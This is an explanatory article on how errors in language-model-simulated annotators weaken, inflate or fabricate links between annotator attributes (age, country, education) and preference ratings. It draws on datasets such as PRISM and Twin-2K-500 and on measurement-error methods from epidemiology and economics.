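# Correcting weakened links between annotator attributes and preferences in AI-simulated feedback

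## Preference data, simulated annotators and the statistics of error

Preference data are records of how people judge the answers of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These people, called annotators, either rate each answer on a scale or choose the better of two answers to the same question. Developers train models on these judgements, so the choice of annotators affects whose tastes the models serve.

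Language models now do much of this judging, often with instructions to answer as a person of a given age, sex, country or political view. This saves a lot of money but creates a statistical problem. Human judgements vary with the person who gives them, and a simulation may shrink that variation, exaggerate it or distort it less regularly. Psychologists, epidemiologists and economists have long had methods for recovering a relationship from badly measured data, but whether those methods work for simulated annotators depends on the kind of error the simulation makes.

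### From judgements to a reward model

A typical record holds a question, two answers and a choice between them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset. In it, a person asked who the president of South Africa was. Flan-T5-XXL answered Jacob Zuma, while GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer.

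Developers collect many thousands of such records and fit a reward model to them. This is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs a single number, a score for the answer. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

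Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for departing too far from its starting behaviour. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

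The formula has no term for the annotator, so it assumes one scoring function for everybody. Liu and colleagues point out that annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, so this assumption can bias the scores. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) analyses a simple case in which the bias reverses the ranking of two answers. Suppose 70% of users prefer one answer to the alternative by one point, and 30% prefer the alternative by five. On average, users are worse off with the first answer, by 0.8 points (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8). But under the Bradley–Terry formula the first group picks it 73% of the time and the second almost never, so it wins about 51% of all comparisons and the reward model gives it the higher score. The pooled choices don't reveal the split between the groups, but a record of who made each choice can.

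### PRISM: ratings with a person attached

Such records are rare. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *PRISM-X* that most early preference datasets, and large later ones such as Chatbot Arena and WildChat, lack stable user identifiers or detailed information about the user. The main exception is PRISM, which a team led from the University of Oxford collected in November and December 2023.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Each participant first filled in a survey covering age, gender, education, employment, marital status, ethnicity, religion, English proficiency, and country of birth and of residence. Participants also described their values in their own words and wrote a short statement of how an AI should behave. They then talked to language models drawn from a pool of 21. Up to four models replied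 to a participant's opening message, and the participant rated each reply by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that participants would not anchor on their earlier scores. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, and the participant rated two more replies at each turn. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, each linked to a participant's profile by a pseudonymous identifier.

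A recorded fact about an annotator, such as age or country, is an *annotator attribute*. The statistical association between an attribute and the annotators' judgements is an *attribute link*, and PRISM contains many. When Kirk and colleagues ordered the 21 models by participants' ratings, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than overall, and Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa.

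Participants chose their own topics, so such gaps between groups can come from what people asked as well as from what they like. In the paper's example, men might ask more about aliens, a subject on which one model happens to be weak. Some of the difference remains when the question is fixed, since people still gave different ratings within clusters of near-identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?" One person's 70 on the rating slider also need not mean the same as another's. The sample leans White, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English.

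Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used the profiles to pick 145 PRISM raters who together matched US adults on seven attributes. They converted PRISM's ratings into pairs by comparing scores only within a single turn, where the same person judged answers to the same message, and trained Llama models of one to eight billion parameters on the 145 raters' choices alone. These models came closer to principles drawn up by a representative US panel than models trained on every PRISM rater did. The method relies on differences between groups in the data. If a simulation had supplied the ratings and understated those differences, changing the mix of raters would have changed the models too little.

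### How a simulated annotator works

A *persona prompt* gives a language model a person's attributes and asks it to answer as that person. The rating or choice the model returns is a *simulated judgement*. In *PRISM-X*, a follow-up with 530 of the original participants, Kirk and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to simulate each participant. They told the model that it was taking part in an evaluation, gave it the participant's demographic profile and own statement of how an AI should behave, and then showed it the transcripts of four conversations, labelled A to D. The model had to rank the four purely on personal preference, return the ranking in a fixed, machine-readable format, and explain it in six to eight sentences.

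Survey researchers use much the same method. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), each prompt gives a country and a year and describes one real participant through their answers to other survey questions. The model must reply with the number of one answer option and a brief reason.

Other personas are much less detailed. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) builds twelve by crossing two ages (25 and 45), two genders and three ethnic groups, to compare them with real annotators from matching groups. A persona like "a 25-year-old Caucasian male" describes a type of person, so all the simulated annotators who fit that description share one persona, and any disagreement among them must come from randomness in the model's output.

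Many simulated judges have no persona. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) used invented personas to vary the questions in their training data, but they gave no persona to Qwen-3-32B, the model that chose between the answers. Labels from such a judge cannot contain a link between annotator attributes and preferences, because the judge has no attributes such as age or country.

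Cost is the most obvious reason to use simulated annotators. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that a preference label cost 6 cents from an AI and 67 cents from a human. The relative gap has since widened. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, reports paying $416 for human labels on 5,000 comments, or 8.3 cents each. GPT-5.2 labelled the full pool of 25,974 comments for $28, about a tenth of a cent each. For complete preference examples, Banerjee and colleagues estimate $1.30 with human annotators and one to two cents with synthetic data, which includes both writing the conversation and judging it. At these prices, a developer can afford to label an entire dataset, even many times.

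Recruitment is the other reason. PRISM recruited through Prolific, an online marketplace for study participants that offered census-matched samples only for the UK and the US. Outside those two countries, the available workers were concentrated in Europe and North America, and PRISM had to run 33 separate national studies to get some balance. A persona prompt can simulate an annotator from any country in seconds, but the groups hardest to recruit are also the ones for which nobody has human answers to check the simulation against.

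Simulated people are now used for more than labelling training data. According to *PRISM-X*, most published methods for personalising a chatbot have been tested on simulated users, and Aouad and colleagues tested their own estimator on "digital twins", simulated personas that they calibrated to real users. Companies also buy access to simulated people for market research. In July, Dina (2026) reported in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* that one supplier, Simile, had raised 200 million dollars at a valuation of two billion. Political campaigns are another market. For *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed researchers about focus groups made up entirely of AI-generated voters.

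### Slope, correlation and spread

Suppose annotators of different ages all rate the same chatbot answer from 1 to 100, and the average rating rises linearly with age, from 50 among 20-year-olds to 66 among 60-year-olds.

The *regression slope* is the change in the average rating for each extra year of age. Here it is 16 points over 40 years, or 0.4 points per year.

The *standard deviation* measures how widely values spread around their average. If half of a group gave a rating of 40 and the other half 80, the average would be 60 and the standard deviation 20. The *variance* is the square of the standard deviation, in this case 400.

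The *correlation* measures the link on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship. It equals the slope times the standard deviation of age, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. With a slope of 0.4 and standard deviations of 15 years and 20 points, the correlation is 0.4 × 15 / 20 = 0.30. Two datasets can have the same slope but different correlations if their ratings vary by different amounts. This matters for simulated annotators, whose answers may be more uniform than people's.

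### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is the share of a measure's variance that is stable across repeated measurements. If ratings have a variance of 400, and 300 of that reappears when the same people rate the same answer a week later, the reliability is 0.75. *Validity* is how well a measure captures what it is meant to, which for a simulated judgement is the judgement the human would have given. A judge that always prefers the longer of two answers has perfect reliability, but if people prefer the longer answer 55% of the time, it agrees with them on only 55% of pairs.

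A language model's judgments can be very consistent, which makes it easy to assume that they also match human preferences. Banerjee and colleagues had Qwen-3-32B judge each of more than 100,000 pairs of answers 32 times, in random order. On average, 92% of the votes on helpfulness matched the majority verdict for the pair. Even with that many pairs, this figure contains no information about what people would have chosen, and Banerjee and colleagues caution that it does not imply that the judge reflects human preferences. They compared a different judge, gpt-oss-20b, with two human annotators on 50 pairs of answers per task. On helpfulness, it agreed with the two annotators 72% and 76% of the time, while they agreed with each other 80% of the time. These figures are rough, because the sample is small and both annotators were also authors of the paper.

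### Two kinds of error

*Classical error* is random error that averages zero and is unrelated to the true value and to every other variable in the analysis. If a coin toss adds 10 points to each rating or subtracts 10, the changes cancel out over many annotators, whatever their age. But the standard deviation of the ratings rises from 20 to about 22.4, which lowers their correlation with age from 0.30 to 0.27. *Attenuation* means that an estimated link is closer to zero than the true one, and *amplification* means that it is further from zero.

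*Differential error* is error whose average depends on the attribute under study. Suppose a language model reproduces the ratings of 20-year-olds correctly but gives ratings 8 points too low when it simulates 60-year-olds. The gap between the two ages falls from 16 points to 8, and if the shortfall grows steadily with age, the slope falls from 0.4 to 0.2 points per year. Averaging a hundred runs would average out random variation between runs but not the 8-point shortfall, which is present in every run. A model that relies on a stereotype of the elderly might instead give ratings 8 points too high for 60-year-olds, which would widen the gap to 24 points.

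### Recovering the human difference

If older and younger annotators differ by 16 points in human data, does a simulated dataset show the same gap? If it shows only 8 points, can we recover the 16 arithmetically?

An analyst can sometimes correct a weakened link between an annotator attribute and a preference by rescaling it. If the analyst knows that the simulation halves every age gap, doubling the simulated gaps corrects them. But the analyst needs a way to estimate that factor, and a factor that is right for age may be wrong for education or country. The simulation may also widen gaps instead of narrowing them. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center report, finds that simulated survey respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups. An analyst who assumed attenuation and scaled up an exaggerated gap would increase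 the error.

The candidate corrections come from fields that have long dealt with measurement error. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that two imperfect measurements correlate less strongly than the things they measure, and he used the reliability of each measurement to estimate the true correlation. In nutritional epidemiology, people misremember what they eat, so researchers often ask a smaller group to keep detailed food records, use those records to estimate the errors in the main questionnaire, and adjust everyone else's results. Economists sometimes handle misreported income and schooling with instrumental variables, which add a second source of information whose errors are unrelated to those of the first.

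In nutrition and economics, measurement error is usually in the explanatory variable, such as diet or years of schooling. With simulated annotators, the attribute is exact because the researcher typed it into the prompt, and the error is in the judgement instead.

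## How errors in a simulated judgement change slopes and correlations

Let $X$ be an annotator attribute, $Y$ the judgement a person would have given, and $\hat{Y}$ the simulated judgement that replaces it. The error is the difference, $\varepsilon = \hat{Y} - Y$. A regression of the human judgements on the attribute has the slope $\mathrm{Cov}(X, Y)/\mathrm{Var}(X)$. The covariance, Cov, is positive if two quantities tend to rise together, negative if one tends to fall as the other rises, and zero if they have no straight-line relationship. Replacing $Y$ with $Y + \varepsilon$ splits the covariance in two:

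$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X, \hat{Y})}{\mathrm{Var}(X)} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X, Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X, \varepsilon)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

The simulated slope is the true slope plus the slope of the error on the attribute. In a large sample, no other property of the error affects the slope.

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with donations and political affiliation in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. Their hypothetical model overestimates donations from one party's supporters by $\delta/2$ and underestimates donations from the other's by the same amount. With equal numbers in each party, the average simulated donation is still right, so checking it would not reveal the errors. But the estimated gap between the parties is off by $\delta$. If one party's supporters really give 10 dollars more and $\delta$ is 4 dollars, the simulated gap is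 14 dollars when the model overestimates their donations and 6 dollars when it underestimates them.

Simulated labels can be highly accurate and still bias a regression. Hullman and colleagues cite a 2024 simulation by Egami and colleagues in which predicted labels matched human labels 90% of the time. Estimates from a regression on those labels were off by roughly 30%, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

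### Three simulations of the same annotators

Suppose equal numbers of younger and older annotators rate a set of answers from 1 to 100. The younger group's average is 56 and the older group's is 64, a gap of 8 points, and the standard deviation of all the ratings is 25. If we code the groups as 0 and 1, the group variable has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the correlation between age group and rating is 8 × 0.5 / 25 = 0.16. Here are three ways a simulation could go wrong:

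| Ratings | Gap between groups | Standard deviation | Correlation with age group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 8 | 25 | 0.16 |
| Case A: random noise | 8 | 29 | 0.137 |
| Case B: everyone pulled towards the average | 3 | 15 | 0.10 |
| Case C: stereotypes | 14 | 14 | 0.50 |

**Case A** adds independent random noise with a standard deviation of 15 to every human rating. This is classical error, so its covariance with age group is zero and the gap stays at 8. The variances add up (625 + 225 = 850), which raises the standard deviation to 29.2 and lowers the correlation to 0.137. Reliability is the share of the noisy ratings' variance that comes from the human ratings, which is 625/850, or 0.74. The noise multiplies the correlation by the square root of the reliability, 0.86.

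The noise also makes the gap harder to estimate, so an analyst needs about 37% more annotators to estimate it as precisely as with the human ratings. This is a minor problem when the annotators are simulated.

**Case B** compresses the scale. Nab, van Smeden and colleagues (2021), in *mecor*, a software package for correcting measurement error, write this kind of error as

$$\hat{Y} = \theta_0 + \theta_1 Y + U$$

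where $U$ is random noise. If $\theta_1$ is 1, the slope on any attribute is unbiased. Otherwise every slope is multiplied by $\theta_1$. In case B, $\theta_1$ is 0.375, so a person who would have given 100, which is 40 points above the overall average of 60, gets a simulated rating of about 75. A person who would have given 20 gets about 45. The average for older annotators falls from 64 to 61.5 and the average for younger ones rises from 56 to 58.5, which leaves a gap of 3.

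Compression alone would leave the correlation with age group at 0.16, because it shrinks the gap and the standard deviation of the ratings, here to 9.4, in the same proportion. In case B, the simulation also adds noise with a standard deviation of 11.7, which lowers the correlation to 0.10.

The average error in case B is −2.5 points for older annotators and +2.5 for younger ones, so the error is differential, even though the model applies one rule to everyone. Epidemiologists often use "differential" more narrowly. *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (VanderWeele and Li, 2018) defines error in an outcome as differential only if the attribute still helps to predict the measurement among people with the same true outcome. By that definition case B is non-differential, because an older and a younger person who would both have given 80 get the same simulated rating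 on average. Whether "non-differential error" is harmful therefore depends on the definition.

**Case C** is differential by both definitions. The model has absorbed an idea of what older people like and applies it to all of them, so the gap grows to 14 points while the ratings within each group bunch together. VanderWeele and Li give a formula that covers all three cases:

$$\text{simulated gap} = \gamma_2 \times \text{true gap} + \gamma_1$$

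Here $\gamma_2$ is how much the simulated rating rises for each extra point of the human rating, within an age group. The direct effect of the attribute, $\gamma_1$, is the difference in simulated ratings between an older and a younger person who would have given the same rating themselves. $\gamma_2$ is 1 in case A and 0.375 in case B, and $\gamma_1$ is 0 in both.

For case C, the table limits the two numbers but doesn't determine them. Within each age group, the standard deviation is 24.7 for human ratings and only 12.1 for simulated ones. If $\gamma_2$ were above 0.49, the simulated ratings would vary more than they do. So the real difference between the groups contributes less than 4 of the 14 points, and at least 10 come directly from the age in the persona prompt.

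Stereotyped data also look unusually precise. With 1,000 simulated annotators, the 95% confidence interval for the gap in case C runs from about 12.5 to 15.5. This is narrower than the interval from 1,000 real people would be, but well above the true value of 8. Adding more simulated annotators would narrow the interval further around 14.

When the attribute affects the simulated rating only through the human rating, as in cases A and B, its correlation with the simulated rating equals its correlation with the human rating multiplied by the correlation between the two ratings. Since the correlation between the two ratings cannot exceed 1, the model must be using the attribute directly if the attribute's correlation is clearly higher with the simulated rating than with the human one.

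### When the judgement is the predictor

An analyst may instead want to use the judgement to explain something else, such as how many days a month a person uses a chatbot. Suppose each extra point of human rating goes with 0.10 more days of use. With the noisy ratings of case A as the predictor, the slope falls to 0.074. The multiplier is the *reliability ratio*, which Nab and colleagues call the attenuation factor:

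$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})} = \frac{625}{850} = 0.74$$

Some people have very high noisy ratings only because the noise happened to raise them. On average, two people whose noisy ratings are 10 points apart differ by only 7.4 points in their human ratings, and their chatbot use differs by the amount expected from a 7.4-point gap. The noise therefore reduces the slope by about a quarter when the rating is the predictor, although it did not change the slope when the rating was the outcome.

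Noise in one predictor also tends to bias the coefficients of the others, and this gets worse as the noise increases (*Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors*, 2025). Suppose age has no effect of its own on chatbot use, and older people use chatbots more only because they rate the answers higher. A regression on age group and the noisy rating would still give older people 0.22 extra days of use a month, because the noisy rating captures only part of the difference in liking between the groups and the age variable picks up the rest. With several error-prone predictors, even classical error can bias a slope in either direction (*A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*).

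For an attribute link, the judgement is the outcome, so the reliability ratio does not apply to its slope.

### When the judgement is a choice

When annotators choose between two answers, even purely random mistakes shrink the slope. Call the answers A and B. Let $a_0$ be the probability that the simulation picks A when the person would have picked B, and $a_1$ the probability that it picks B when the person would have picked A. If a share $p$ of a group prefers A, the simulated share is

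$$p^* = a_0 + (1 - a_0 - a_1)\,p$$

If the error rates are the same in both groups, the simulated gap between them is the real gap multiplied by $1 - a_0 - a_1$. Suppose 60% of older annotators and 50% of younger ones prefer A, and the simulation gets 15% of the A choices and 15% of the B choices wrong. The simulated shares are 57% and 50%, so the 10-point gap becomes 7 points. If the two error rates add up to 1, the simulated choice contains no information about the real one and the gap disappears.

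An error in recording a choice between two responses can't be classical, because its direction depends on the true choice. If the person prefers the first response, the only possible mistake is to record the second, and vice versa. This is similar to case B, where the error pulls high ratings down and low ratings up.

The loss can be larger on the scale that reward models use, because the Bradley–Terry model converts shares into score differences through their log-odds. If 60% of one group and 50% of the other prefer A, the 15% error rates cut the difference in log-odds from 0.41 to 0.28, a loss of about 30%. If the shares are 95% and 85%, the difference falls from 1.21 to 0.41, a loss of two-thirds, although the gap in percentage points again shrinks from 10 to 7. The loss is greatest for near-unanimous preferences because a few mistaken choices make a group look much less certain than it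 is.

If the error rates differ between groups, the gap can also grow. Suppose exactly half of each group prefers A, but the simulation wrongly picks A for 25% of the older annotators who prefer B and only 15% of the younger ones. It then assigns A to 55% of older annotators and 50% of younger ones, a 5-point gap even though the groups' true preferences are the same. VanderWeele and Li prove a limit on such false gaps. The observed ratio here is 55/50, or 1.10. For the gap to be entirely false, the model must be at least 1.10 times as likely to pick A for an older annotator as for a younger one with the same true preference, either among those who prefer A or among those who prefer B. A small difference in error rates can meet this condition. For example, a false-A rate of 16.5% for older annotators and 15% for younger ones would be enough, although it would not produce the whole gap by itself.

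TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, found a false link of this kind in real data. They took 448,000 comments from news websites that people had labelled for toxicity and, in November 2022, had Google's Perspective classifier label them too. Perspective agreed with the human labels 92% of the time, but it was more likely to wrongly flag a comment as toxic if the writer mentioned their race or ethnicity. They then used a regression to predict toxicity from the number of likes a comment received, whether it disclosed the writer's identity, and the interaction of the two. Comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic when the regression used Perspective's labels, but the researchers detected no relationship when it used the human labels.

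The example uses comments instead of annotators, and a classifier, Perspective, instead of a language model simulating a person. But the regression has the same form, and the example shows that an error tied to one variable can create a link with another. TeBlunthuis and colleagues also reviewed 48 studies that used automated text classifiers. Most reported their classifier's accuracy, but only one reported correcting its results for the classifier's mistakes.

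### When the model returns the average for the persona

A persona prompt rarely contains enough information to produce the distorted copy of one person's judgement assumed so far. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives the example of two 67-year-old white women with identical demographic profiles, one of whom eats 800 kilocalories and the other 2,200. A model given only the profile cannot tell them apart, so the best it can do is return the average for women like them.

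Suppose a model does this perfectly for ratings, and returns the correct human average for every persona. Each person's own rating is then the simulated rating plus a personal deviation that the model had no way of knowing:

$$Y = \hat{Y} + U$$

Statisticians call this *Berkson error*, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1950. *Berkson measurement error in epidemiology* (Freedman, 2021) gives Berkson's example of a laboratory worker who pipettes a set volume into a test tube. The true volume varies around the set volume. With classical error, the measurements vary around the truth instead.

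The deviations average zero within each persona, so they average zero for both older and younger annotators. The covariance between age group and the error is therefore zero, and the gap stays at 8 points. The same is true of every attribute in the prompt. *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* (2022) states more generally that if the prediction is the expected value given a set of variables, its error is uncorrelated with all of them.

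However, if the attributes in the prompt account for 20% of the variance in human ratings, the simulated ratings have a standard deviation of only 11.2, compared with 25 for the human ones. The gap between the age groups is still 8 points, so the correlation with age group rises from 0.16 to 0.36. If the prompt contained only the age group, every older annotator would get 64 and every younger one 56, and the correlation would be exactly 1. An analyst who reported correlations would conclude that the model exaggerates the role of age, even though the gap in points is correct.

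A high simulated correlation can therefore come from a stereotype, as in case C, or from correct averages with no individual variation around them. The gap in points distinguishes the two, but only if there are human data to compare it with.

A model could avoid the problem by drawing each rating at random from the true distribution for the persona. The gap, the standard deviation and the correlation would then match those in the human ratings, although individual ratings would still be wrong. In practice, the ratings usually vary too little. Hullman and colleagues cite six studies that found less variance in language models' answers than in people's. TeBlunthuis and colleagues set Berkson error aside for automated classifiers because they found it hard to imagine predictions that varied less than the human labels used for training, but studies of simulated annotators often find such low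 variance.

### When an attribute is missing from the prompt

Suppose the same ideal model receives each person's age, sex and country but not their education. Two people who differ only in education get identical simulated ratings. If education is unrelated to the three attributes in the prompt, the simulated gap in ratings between education levels is zero, however large the gap is among real people. If younger annotators are better educated, some of the gap remains, because the prompt includes age.

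Statisticians face the same problem when they fill in missing survey answers. If their model leaves out a variable, the filled-in answers lose their link with that variable, and any analysis that mixes them with real answers understates that link. For example, if human ratings showed an 8-point education gap and simulated ratings showed none, a dataset with half of each would show a 4-point gap.

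The persona averages above did not weaken the age gap, which seems to contradict Freedman's summary table. In that table, classical error weakens a slope if it is in the predictor but not if it is in the outcome, while Berkson error weakens a slope if it is in the outcome but not if it is in the predictor. But Freedman assumes that the attribute and the measurement are unrelated among people with the same true outcome, and that assumption fails when the model receives the attribute directly. In *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error* (2001), the economists Hyslop and Imbens studied data that consist of best predictions. They also found that error in the outcome biases slopes towards zero, and they traced the bias to the information behind the prediction, which for a simulated annotator includes the prompt.

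Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, derive how much of a link survives under one particular assumption. They consider outcomes predicted by ordinary linear regression, which are always less spread out than the real ones. Among people with the same true outcome $y$, the average prediction is

$$E(\hat{Y} \mid Y = y) = \mu + R^2\,(y - \mu)$$

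where $\mu$ is the overall average and $R^2$ is the share of the outcome's variance that the prediction accounts for. If a further variable is related to the prediction only through the true outcome, its slope is multiplied by the same $R^2$. With an $R^2$ of 0.2, an 8-point gap would become 1.6 points.

This is a strong assumption, and it suits a variable that results from the outcome better than one that helps to cause it. Education presumably influences what people like. If it is unrelated to the attributes in the prompt, the gap remaining in the simulated judgements is zero rather than 1.6 points. If it is closely related to them, more than a fifth of the gap could remain. So $R^2$ is only a rough guide to how much of the gap is lost when an attribute is omitted, and dividing by it is a poor way to correct for that loss.

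In Freedman's nutrition data, predicted values understated a dietary difference between education groups. An equation from the OPEN study predicted the amount of potassium in people's diets, relative to calories, from a food questionnaire, sex and age, but not education. For 50-year-old women, the predicted values rose from 1,093 milligrams per 1,000 kilocalories among those with a high-school education to 1,159 among those with a postgraduate degree, a difference of 66. An unbiased estimate put the figures at 996 and 1,216, a difference of 220. The predictions kept about 30% of the education gap, whereas their $R^2$ was 0.23. Freedman also rescaled the predictions using a factor of 0.226, which gave a gap of 254, somewhat too large.

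In that study, a urine test measured potassium better, so the loss was visible. A simulated dataset has no such check unless someone collects human judgements. Omission is also easy to overlook because the analyst can still match each person's recorded education to their simulated rating and run the regression as usual.

### One small gap, several possible faults

Several faults can produce attenuation. An analyst might find a 3-point age gap in simulated ratings and suspect that the human gap is larger.

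If the model has compressed everybody's ratings, as in case B, dividing by 0.375 restores the 8-point age gap. If it rates every older annotator 5 points too low and is otherwise accurate, adding 5 points to their ratings corrects the gap. Dividing by 0.375 here would also give the right age gap, but it would inflate a correctly simulated 8-point education gap to about 21 points. If age was missing from the prompt, the analyst can add it and rerun the simulation, though the model may then stereotype annotators by age. If the only error is random noise, the human gap is also about 3 points, and the simulated gap needs no correction.

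The reliability ratio is especially easy to misuse because an analyst can estimate a model's random noise without any human data, by running the model several times. In case A, dividing the slope by the reliability of 0.74 would turn a correct gap of 8 into 10.9. Only the correlation needs adjusting in that case, by dividing it by the square root of the reliability.

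## How much of a person's judgement a simulation recovers

In the examples so far, each human rating counted as the truth. But people who judge the same thing twice often give different answers, and no simulation can predict the part of a judgement that changes at random. Human consistency therefore limits how accurately a simulation can predict judgements, and a fair test compares the simulation with that limit instead of with perfect accuracy.

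### How consistently people judge

The Twin-2K-500 dataset contains 2,058 people's answers to more than 500 questions, asked in four waves, the last of which repeated 88 of the questions. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, analysed 49 questions that participants had answered twice, typically about four weeks apart. They converted each answer to a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracted the *item mean*, the average human answer to that question, to get the person's deviation. Deviations on the two occasions had a correlation of 0.612.

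A person's deviations on the two occasions share only their stable part, so the correlation between them is the reliability. Of the variance, 61.2% is stable and 38.8% is noise that is new each time. A simulation that predicted everyone's stable views exactly would reach a squared correlation of 0.612 with their deviations, which is the maximum possible. A person's own earlier answer has a squared correlation of only 0.37 (0.612 squared) with their later one, because the earlier answer contains noise too.

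The limit on how much of a person's judgement a simulation can recover depends on the topic. The stable share was 75% for participants' own support for ten policies, but 52% for the 29 questions outside the policy task.

People's judgements of chatbots may be more or less stable than their answers to survey questions. PRISM-X offers a rough check. Its participants talked to four models at once, ranked them, and then rated each from 0 to 100. Kirk and colleagues converted the ratings into a second ranking and compared the two using Kendall's tau. Four models form six pairs. To calculate tau, take the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtract the number they put in opposite orders, and divide the result by six. Identical rankings score 1 and random ones average 0. The average tau was 0.57, so the two rankings agreed on roughly 79% of pairs. The same model came first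 in both rankings in 68.8% of trials. Since participants gave both judgements in one sitting, 0.57 probably overstates how well they would reproduce a ranking a month later.

Some participants in the original PRISM data rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which argues that annotations may not reflect genuine preferences, examines 44 of these repeats. In one, a participant rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The average difference across the 44 cases was 35 points, but this is not a measure of overall reliability, because the researchers kept only pairs of ratings at least 15 points apart. That excluded every repeat on which a person roughly agreed with themselves, so the 44 cases could have come from 60 pairs of repeated ratings or from more than 500. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge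 that their sample cannot show how common such inconsistency is.

They also report that 136 of 683 pairs of ratings on near-identical prompts, or 20%, differed by at least 15 points. Only 65 of these pairs involved the same answer, and a person can reasonably give different scores to two different answers, so the 20% isn't an error rate either.

Their second dataset, PluriHarms, is more informative because they selected its prompts for similarity of meaning rather than disagreement. When 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of equivalent prompts from 0 to 100, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. These figures are also rough, because they come from only three pairs of prompts, one of them about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. Annotators who were less consistent than the median gave harm ratings 13 points lower on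 average, so human inconsistency does not always average out to zero. However, demographic and ideological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, which suggests that it barely distorts attribute links.

### General tendencies and particular tastes

Ahn and colleagues split the stable part of a deviation further, so that an answer has four components:

$$\text{answer} = \text{item mean} + \text{person signal} + \text{person-by-item signal} + \text{noise}$$

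The person signal is someone's general tendency to answer high or low. The person-by-item signal is their stable reaction to a particular question, beyond that tendency. Suppose a chatbot's answer has an average rating of 60. One annotator usually rates 5 points above average, and she likes this answer 12 points more than that tendency would predict. Noise that day lowers her rating by 3 points, so she gives the answer 60 + 5 + 12 − 3 = 74.

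In Twin-2K-500, the person signal makes up 6.4% of the variance in deviations and the person-by-item signal makes up 54.8%. The person-by-item signal also matters more for preference data. When an annotator chooses between two answers, her general generosity raises both scores equally and cancels out, so only the person-by-item signal can make her stable preference differ from the average person's.

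Ahn and colleagues used published predictions from GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, to measure how much of each signal a simulation captures. The model's persona prompts contained each participant's earlier survey answers, but not their answers to the 49 test questions. The predictions accounted for 32% of the person signal and only 10% of the person-by-item signal. Participants' own earlier answers to the same questions accounted for 88% and 58%.

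The 10% is an average of very unequal results. On participants' own support for policies, the model recovered about a quarter of the person-by-item signal. On the 29 questions outside the policy task, it recovered less than 1%, although people's answers contained nearly as much of this signal. The personas may have lacked the relevant information, or the model may have failed to use it, and this comparison cannot distinguish between the two.

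Ahn and colleagues found a similar weakness in three other datasets. The first is a digital-twin megastudy by Tianyi Peng and colleagues, who simulated people from the Twin-2K-500 pool and tried to predict their answers in 19 new studies. The second, SocSci210, is a collection of 210 social science experiments. The third is the 2016 political survey from the American National Election Studies (ANES).

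| Dataset | Model | Squared correlation with individual deviations | Spread of answers relative to people's | Accuracy of simulation | Accuracy of item mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | GPT-4.1 (2025) | 4.4% | 0.63 | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini (2025) | 5.3% | 0.58 | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| SocSci210 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B (2024) | 1.8% | 0.49 | 71.4 | 73.3 |
| ANES | GPT-3 (2020) | 10.8% | 0.99 | 75.3 | 76.6 |

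The third column has a ceiling of 61.2% in Twin-2K-500, so GPT-4.1-mini reached about 9% of what was possible. GPT-3, the oldest model, has the highest figure, but that figure comes from only four questions. It did well on ideology (21%) and party identification (19%) but predicted almost nothing about patriotism (0.05%).

The correlations are small but not due to chance. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the megastudy predictions to other participants 10,000 times, the squared correlation fell from 4.4% to at most 0.04%, so GPT-4.1 was using something about each person. They also cite the megastudy's own average correlation of about 0.197 across people, calculated separately for each of 164 questions. Squaring it gives 3.9%, close to the figure in the table. Two other studies they cite found a median correlation of 0.028 and averages from 0.08 to 0.29, depending on the persona.

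The fourth column gives the standard deviation of the simulated answers to a typical question, divided by that of the human answers. In three of the four datasets, the simulated answers varied much less than the human ones. Their distributions also had the wrong shape, so rescaling them to the human standard deviation would not make them match.

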